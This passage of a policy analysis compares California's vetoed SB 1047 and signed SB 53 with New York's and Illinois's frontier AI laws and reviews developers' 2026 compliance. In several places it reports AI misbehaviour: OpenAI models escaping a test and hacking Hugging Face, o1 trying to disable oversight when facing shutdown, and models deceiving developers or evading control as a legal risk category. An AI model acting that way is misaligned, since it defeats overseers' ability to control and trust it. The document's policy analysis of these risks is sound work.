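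Other companies objected to the bill's effect on business. Meta said the bill would make California unfavorable for AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Many startups and venture capitalists called it overreach for a young technology, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. The investor Marc Andreessen later thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism".

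Developers of open models, which anyone can download and change, worried that they would be held liable for what others did with their models. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, told Roll Call that a developer who had run all the proper tests could still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. The AI Alliance, which speaks for open-model developers, predicted that startups would lose access to advanced models.

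The bill's text supports part of this worry. It required developers to assess in advance how others might modify their models, for example by removing safeguards, which is very hard when anyone can modify them. But developers were liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, so Surman's careful developer would have had a good defense. The drafting was also muddled. Read literally, the bill treated a copy given a little extra training (fine-tuning) as a "derivative" only if that training cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly every hobbyist's version. A court might have read it differently.

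On August 15 eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare intervention in state politics. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group. The others were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring real ones such as deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi also warned against the bill.

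Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again after the committee's amendments. They now praised the public reporting and whistleblower provisions but still opposed the bill. They argued that California could not stop a developer in another state from releasing a model openly, and that Californians would download it. They had often defended California's laws against federal preemption, but thought the state should leave this subject to Congress.

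Their best argument was that the methods were immature, and it applies most strongly to the audits. Without agreed standards, an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but can say much less about whether those tests were any good. Anthropic agreed that nobody yet knew the best practices, but thought the law should therefore let companies choose their own methods and give them a reason to develop better ones.

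### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected instead to the bill's design. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for not considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

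The point about smaller models was a good one. Developers soon found ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and the bill could not have fully adapted. The state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but the $100 million floor on training costs would still have exempted a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train. That is a reason to add a rule for smaller models, but the bill could still have reduced the risk from the dangerous models it covered, and the veto left models of every size without a rule.

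The argument about use is weaker. It suits hiring software, where the danger depends on what an employer does with a score. The harms in SB 1047 depend much more on what a model can do. Someone planning an attack could use the same general-purpose chatbot that other people use for email. Newsom complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", but its main duties fell on the developer, and a shop that used a covered model to answer customers would have had no duties.

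A rule based on use also does little to regulate a model that nobody is using yet. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. No hospital, bank or employer had deployed the models in a high-risk setting.

Newsom's demand for evidence was reasonable, but SB 1047 would have produced some of that evidence through test records, audits and incident reports. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of how customers use a model. Either regulating by size was not his decisive objection, or he could accept it once the duties were lighter.

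### The predictions

Both sides made forecasts. The veto made it impossible to test their forecasts about what would happen if the bill became law, but people can still check the ones about AI or Congress.

| Prediction | Who made it | Depended on the bill becoming law? | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and entrepreneurs leave California | OpenAI | Yes | No direct test |
| Developers close their models, or open development moves elsewhere | Lofgren and Eshoo | Yes | No direct test |
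| The public gets a false sense of security | Newsom | Yes | No direct test |
| Serious misuse becomes possible, perhaps within one to three years | Anthropic | No | By mid-2025, developers were reporting much stronger biological capabilities |
| Congress does not act in time | Anthropic | No | Congress has still passed no general AI law |
| Smaller models may become as dangerous as the largest | Newsom | No | Performance got cheaper, which is not proof of equal danger |

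In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren had also warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere. Moving might not have helped them much, because the bill defined a developer by the model it trained, not by where it had its headquarters.

Because SB 1047 never took effect, SB 53 offers only a partial test of the warnings that it would drive companies away. Those warnings would look much stronger if companies had left California over the lighter law, but if they stay, it shows only that they can tolerate lighter duties. OpenAI's change of position is more informative. It had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It would hardly have done so if it expected any tough state law to drive away its engineers, although it may also have wanted to influence a revision it saw coming.

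The Hugging Face breach, about two years after the letters, is evidence that losing control of a model is not just a hypothetical risk. The breach was an accident during testing, so it doesn't confirm Anthropic's forecast about misuse.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under that bill, OpenAI might well have had to report the breach within 72 hours.

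Wiener says that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, but a duty to report a breach would not in itself have prevented one. The bill's ban on unreasonably risky use did not apply to reasonable evaluation, so prevention would have depended on how well OpenAI had secured its tests and whether an auditor had noticed any weakness, which nobody can now determine. Newsom revived parts of the vetoed bill by executive order in September 2026, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

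### The California report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17. It took no position on any particular bill.

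Bommasani and colleagues call their report's approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should draw on their expertise. But they also have a commercial interest in the results, so someone independent should be able to check their claims.

The report also supplied some of the evidence Newsom had asked for. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in a test. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. In another experiment, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases when the test indicated that it would be shut down. The report concluded that oversight should extend to testing and use inside the companies. Much of this evidence came from the developers themselves, which is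 a good argument for verifying what they report.

In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. The report recommends more disclosure about training data, safety, security, testing before release and effects after release. It says a disclosure rule is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it requires uncontroversial facts and is not too burdensome. It also recommends legal protection for outside researchers, because many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research and let the company ban people who do it. Commenters replied that outside evaluation was immature and had few standards, which was similar to what the members of Congress had said about SB 1047.

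Many existing whistleblower laws protect only employees who report a violation of the law. An AI company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and an employee who reported that might have no protection. The report therefore suggests that legislators consider covering good-faith reports about a wider range of risks. It also raises the possibility of protecting contractors, but notes that this would cost companies more.

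**Incident reporting.** The report favors combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. It recommends starting with a narrow list of harms, because broad criteria have swamped some other reporting systems with trivial cases, and then widening the list as officials learn. It acknowledges that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with vaccine reactions. The drawback of starting narrow became clear when the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold. The advice works only if someone has the authority to widen the criteria quickly, which the report suggests giving to agencies.

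The report compares four ways to decide whom a law covers: the size of the company, the cost of the model, its measured capabilities, and its effects once people use it. It advises against relying on training compute alone, but says compute could work as an easy first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training starts but can measure a model's capabilities only afterwards. The report also warns that a rule can fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, citing the missing audits under New York City's hiring law.

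It also questions general measures of company size, because small companies can build powerful models. SB 53 nonetheless reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That spares startups the cost, but it would give a small company with a very dangerous model lighter duties than a large company.

None of the report's eight main principles calls for a shutdown capability or a new liability rule. On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to include published safety protocols and incident reports, and kept its whistleblower protections, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The timing was good because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. Industry lobbying had weakened the bill further by the time it reached Newsom in September, as Winshell (2025)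 reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

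## What the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws require

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. It bans no models and sets no safety standard of its own. New York and Illinois have since copied most of SB 53's definitions, so its wording matters beyond California.

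### Who has to comply

According to the statute's text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations counts later training, such as fine-tuning, as well as the original run. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a big company from escaping the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

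Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Most other duties, and the civil penalties, apply only to large developers. A smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under it, though prosecutors might try the Unfair Competition Law instead.

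### The framework and the reports

SB 53 requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could apparently satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses any.

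Developers must review the framework every year. They may weaken it, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Outsiders might therefore learn of a relaxed safeguard a month after the company relaxed it.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report includes the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The system cards that companies already publish with new models count if they contain this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

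A model can be dangerous before its release, for instance if it evades oversight while the company's staff are using it. Large developers must therefore send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Only the state sees them under the signed law, although the July 2025 version of the bill would have made companies publish the assessments.

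### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
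- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

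The signed law's provision on cyberattacks is narrower than the July version in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which also covered models that assist in a cyberattack. Under the signed law, if a criminal gang closely directed a model during a deadly attack on a power grid, the deaths might not count. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had complained that existing software can already assist in a cyberattack. They were right, but the bill's thresholds for deaths and damage already excluded minor attacks.

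### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The table compares the incidents developers must report under the signed law with those in the July version, including the amendments the committee proposed that month.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration (removal from the company's systems) | The same, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
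| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The same words |
| Loss of control | Loss of control that causes death, bodily injury or property loss | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior | The same, but only "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |
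| New capability | A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Not an incident |

Under the signed law, deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign government stole a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES until someone was hurt, and by then the government might have made many copies. The state also concluded that the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 did not meet the reporting threshold.

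The California report advised starting with a narrow list to avoid a flood of trivial cases. That is a weak reason to leave out stolen weights, because the law covers only a handful of companies and they are unlikely to lose their weights often enough to cause a flood. The narrower definitions also leave out many near misses, so the state loses much of what it might have learned.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also submit reports. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. Cal OES can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 gives it no specific power to investigate a company or order a fix.

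### What the public will see

Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Confidentiality makes sense for a report that describes an unfixed weakness, and it may make companies more candid. But it also keeps journalists and researchers from checking how well the state handles what it receives.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and legislature an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because the law covers few companies and sets a high threshold for incidents, the first report may cover one incident or none. Aggregated information about a single incident would either reveal almost nothing or identify the company. A report of zero incidents could mean that the models behaved well, that companies failed to notice or report something, or that what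 went wrong was below the threshold. Cal OES could make the report more useful by stating how many submissions it received from the public and why it judged that they did not qualify.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its published framework. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report legal violations, so it now covers those who report a breach of the framework, including people outside the safety team. This closes part of the gap in whistleblower protection that the California report had identified.

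SB 53's additional protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation, or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. The list does not include journalists. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

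The July version also protected contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers. The Chamber's coalition objected to calling them employees, because this could confuse their legal status, but it suggested covering them under a new term, "covered person". Legislators removed contractors instead. Contractors hired to attack and test companies' models therefore lack the new protections, even though they may see the most alarming results.

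### Audits, penalties and what each side got

In July the committee had added annual audits by independent third parties, starting in 2030. Auditors would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and listed any passages too unclear to judge compliance. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It acknowledged that few qualified auditors existed, but argued that giving more than four years' notice of the requirement would help create a market for them.

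The committee also cited New York's RAISE Act as a precedent for audits, but it seems to have relied on an outdated draft. Its footnote links to the bill's A version, and the legislature passed the B version. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that audits appeared in earlier drafts but not in the final law.

By September the bill no longer required audits. The committee's analysis that month, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists this among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", without identifying who had objected to audits. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the whole bill as burdensome and speculative. The Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators made further changes, and they kept that position after the September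 cuts.

Some of the changes were not what these groups had asked for. The Chamber's coalition wanted the law to focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful models. Legislators instead raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, which made company size matter more.

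The new penalties were also not simply weaker:

| Violation | July 2025 maximum | Signed law's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Either knowing or seriously dangerous, but not both | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and seriously dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and seriously dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

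The signed law lowered the maximum fine only for repeated violations of the most serious kind. It raised the maximum for minor violations a hundredfold and dropped the 30-day correction period, which explains why the Chamber's coalition complained of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". A court must still set the fine according to severity, so a late document is unlikely to bring a fine close to $1 million.

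Even the maximum fine may be too small to change a decision about a release. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $9.6 million a week. If delaying a release by a week would cost it that much, a single fine would not make the delay worthwhile. Fines for several violations might, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court would have to decide whether skipping ten promised tests is one violation or ten.

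Supporters gained legal force for promises that companies had been free to abandon. Anthropic wrote in support that, without the law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. As with SB 1047, Anthropic had a commercial reason to want its rivals held to practices it already followed, but its argument is still sound because companies are most likely to abandon a voluntary policy when following it would hurt their business.

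### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the New York bill would have prohibited releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced the original text with one based on SB 53.

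Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's annual audits as a significant step beyond the other two laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
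| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Responsible office | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
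| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| First annual report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

All three laws require reports of the same four kinds of incident, so a company that operates in all three states will probably write one report and meet the shortest deadline. California may then get its reports sooner without changing its law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, and Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. But because New York and Illinois copied California's incident definitions, none of the laws covers stolen weights that have not yet hurt anyone, and comparing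 the states can't show whether a broader definition would have worked better.

New York's main addition is a form of registration. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement with the new office disclosing its contacts and significant owners. This is much weaker than a license because the office doesn't approve models, but it should at least show which large companies think the law covers them. Developers also share the cost of running the program, which should help the state avoid New York City's mistake of giving its consumer department no new resources when it took on the hiring law.

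The new office can also adopt rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). After a hearing, it can act on its own against a developer that hasn't filed its statement. The statute gives the attorney general the power to sue for the main penalties, though Troutman Pepper Locke describes the department as the enforcer.

Illinois goes furthest on verification. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to read sensitive material on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the full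 report.

The audit measures compliance, so a company could do very well by following weak rules. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. Still, an outside auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, which someone reading the company's website almost certainly could not. California's legislators took up audits again in 2026.

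None of the three laws lets members of the public sue a developer for failing to file a required report or follow its framework. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out such suits, while California lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties but has no equally explicit ban on other suits. Employees in California can sue over retaliation.

### When a federal rule can replace a state one

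SB 53 lets federal incident reporting replace the state's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

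The clause covers only incident reporting, so the developer must still publish its framework and transparency reports. A developer that fails to meet the federal standard also violates SB 53, so California could enforce federal guidance that no federal agency is able or willing to enforce.

But the federal standard doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California. If every developer switched to it, Cal OES could lose the information it needs for its annual summary. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send its office a copy of each federal report when they file it. Illinois would let compliance with a federal standard satisfy its whole act, but only if that standard also required equivalent independent audits. Developers that want a single federal procedure therefore have a reason to accept audits as part of it.

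These clauses can reduce duplicate paperwork without preempting state law, but only if a federal standard exists and the state judges it strong enough. They would not help a company that wants relief from the substance of the state rules.

### How much self-written rules can achieve

The argument for transparency rests largely on how quickly AI changes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with mandatory disclosure because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". If legislators had named particular safety tests in 2025, the list might already be out of date. Under SB 53, a company can adopt a better test as soon as someone invents one. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare what companies do, and legislators can later require the practices that work.

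A company can revise its safety rules under SB 53 in days, but the state needs a new statute to change which companies must have them. The bill's July version would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Chamber's coalition objected to giving an official that much power, and legislators instead required annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, the first due by January 1, 2027.

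The most serious problem with self-written standards is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Suppose one developer pledges to postpone a release if outside testers find that the model gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon, while a rival pledges only to "consider" such findings. If testers find this problem in both models and both companies release them anyway, the first has broken the law, but the second can claim to have followed its framework. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, and the discarded audits would have drawn attention to that vagueness.

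Revisions to the bill made this problem worse. The July version required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail". The Chamber's coalition objected that publishing detailed cybersecurity practices was almost like a bank posting the location of its cameras and the routines of its guards. That is a good argument about cybersecurity but a poor one about release decisions, because a thief gains nothing from knowing which test results would make a company hold back a model. The signed law dropped the phrase for every topic, although an exception for security would have been enough.

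A framework can still matter even without a fine. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so someone injured by a model could cite the developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of carelessness. Employees also have a specific breach to report if their company ignores its own rules.

New York may be able to reduce the vagueness without new legislation. Its law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and the Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is enough. Since the three states require nearly identical frameworks, developers would probably write one document that meets New York's standard and publish it everywhere.

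## How developers complied in California, January to July 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. By June, five of the largest US developers had published or updated safety frameworks, but this is weak evidence of the law's effect because they already had similar policies. A clearer change is that two of them now keep their commitments under the law and their voluntary commitments in separate documents. Outsiders also accused a developer of breaking the law, possibly for the first time.

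### What the companies published

Just before SB 53 took effect, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, listed twelve companies with voluntary safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the five companies Brookings names as covered by the law. Twenty companies had promised at the Seoul summit or later to publish such a policy, so at least eight had not. A legal duty could have led those eight to publish one, but some of them may be too small or too far from the frontier for SB 53 to cover.

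On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) announced its own compliance framework on May 28, almost five months after the law took effect. Until then, public debate about its compliance focused on its older Preparedness Framework.

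The table adds three developers and the safety framework grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence until June 3.

| Developer | Document | What was new or notable | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | A legal document separate from its voluntary policy | B- |
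| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | One document for California and the European Union; adds harmful manipulation | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Updated Frontier Safety Framework | Adds manipulation, misalignment and internal use | C |
| Meta | Updated framework | More detail on how it identifies risks | C- |
| xAI | Updated framework | No procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision | D |

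Transparency reports changed even less. OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing system cards with their new models, and SB 53 accepts these cards as transparency reports. Outsiders can't check whether developers filed their confidential summaries of risks from using their models internally.

Some of the new material is probably due more to the European code of practice than to California's law. OpenAI had dropped manipulation from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, as Marchetti notes in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. OpenAI restored it in the May document, which was written to satisfy both the European code and SB 53. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for it after release instead of testing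 for it beforehand.

### Separate legal and voluntary promises

Anthropic said it would use its new framework to comply with SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI similarly designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its frontier AI framework under California law and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further.

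The division matters because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its frontier AI framework, but breaking a separate voluntary policy isn't clearly unlawful. A company still can't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, so claiming to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it would be risky. But the company could drop a promise from that policy without publishing the justification that SB 53 requires for changes to the framework.

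The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached their danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. When it published its compliance framework, Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning transparency practices as competition grew. That may be true of the practices the law requires, but the law did not stop companies from weakening their pause pledges.

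There is a reasonable argument for keeping two documents. A company that could be fined for missing an ambitious target has a good reason not to set one, so a voluntary policy may contain better ideas than one required by law. However, the state has the least power to enforce the most ambitious promises.

### Internal use and danger thresholds

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. It doesn't say which cases. Read literally, the framework could leave out the risk that an employee misuses an unreleased model to plan an attack.

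Google DeepMind added internal use to its framework. Anthropic's compliance framework covers sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and the company later disclosed an unreleased internal model in a voluntary report. The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff used a model widely. That advice seemed even sounder after the Hugging Face breach in July.

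OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The tiers for loss of control are mostly provisional.

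These descriptions make clear what worries OpenAI, but the company decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment". A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that such a judgment broke the framework. The institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers and wants OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. Numerical thresholds would be easier to enforce, though a company could train or test a model in ways that kept it just below them.

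### What the scores show

For the index, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. The Future of Life Institute then averaged the grades. Among the five US developers, only Meta's overall grade improved between winter 2025 and summer 2026, from D to D+. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI fell from D to F.

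The grades are a poor measure of compliance, though the result is disappointing for the first months of a safety law. The experts applied their own standards of good practice, which are much stricter than SB 53. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so a company's overall grade could fall even if its framework improved. One of the seven experts leads Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, so the panel was not neutral on how much safety regulation companies need.

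*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers a better baseline. It scored twelve companies' frameworks shortly before the law took effect. Scores for openness about test results ranged from 0% to 77%, with Anthropic highest, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft at 64%. All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and without suppression. Scoring the 2026 frameworks by the same criteria would show which promises changed after the law took effect, but researchers would still have to separate California's influence from Europe's.

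### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The accusation concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework.

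According to the Midas Project, the framework required extra safeguards to prevent any model in that category from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, releasing the model without those safeguards would violate state law.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it released with the model. Its tests and an internal advisory group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but the company acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

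The Midas Project was not persuaded, pointing out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, didn't think the rule was ambiguous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks". That gives the critics some support, but the same passage describes a user steering the model as it works, which is different from full autonomy.

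The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the allegation.

Even so, the episode was a useful test of how a voluntary promise becomes enforceable. Within days of the release, people outside the company compared its published framework with its safety report and found a possible breach. They could have done this before 2026, but the company would have risked only embarrassment, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general could seek a fine.

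A court would first have to decide who gets to interpret a company's own rules. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they hesitate to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI's explanation raises another legal problem, because if the safety report materially changed the framework instead of just clarifying it, SB 53 required the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

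The framework that OpenAI published in May would make a similar accusation much harder to bring. It doesn't contain the disputed rule about safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. Instead, OpenAI promises to use "appropriate" safeguards and not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It says it "may" ask outside experts for help. This wording is what we would expect if companies respond to SB 53 by making vaguer promises, though OpenAI could have had other reasons for it, such as needing one document to satisfy two legal systems. The attorney general might argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts, since OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices.

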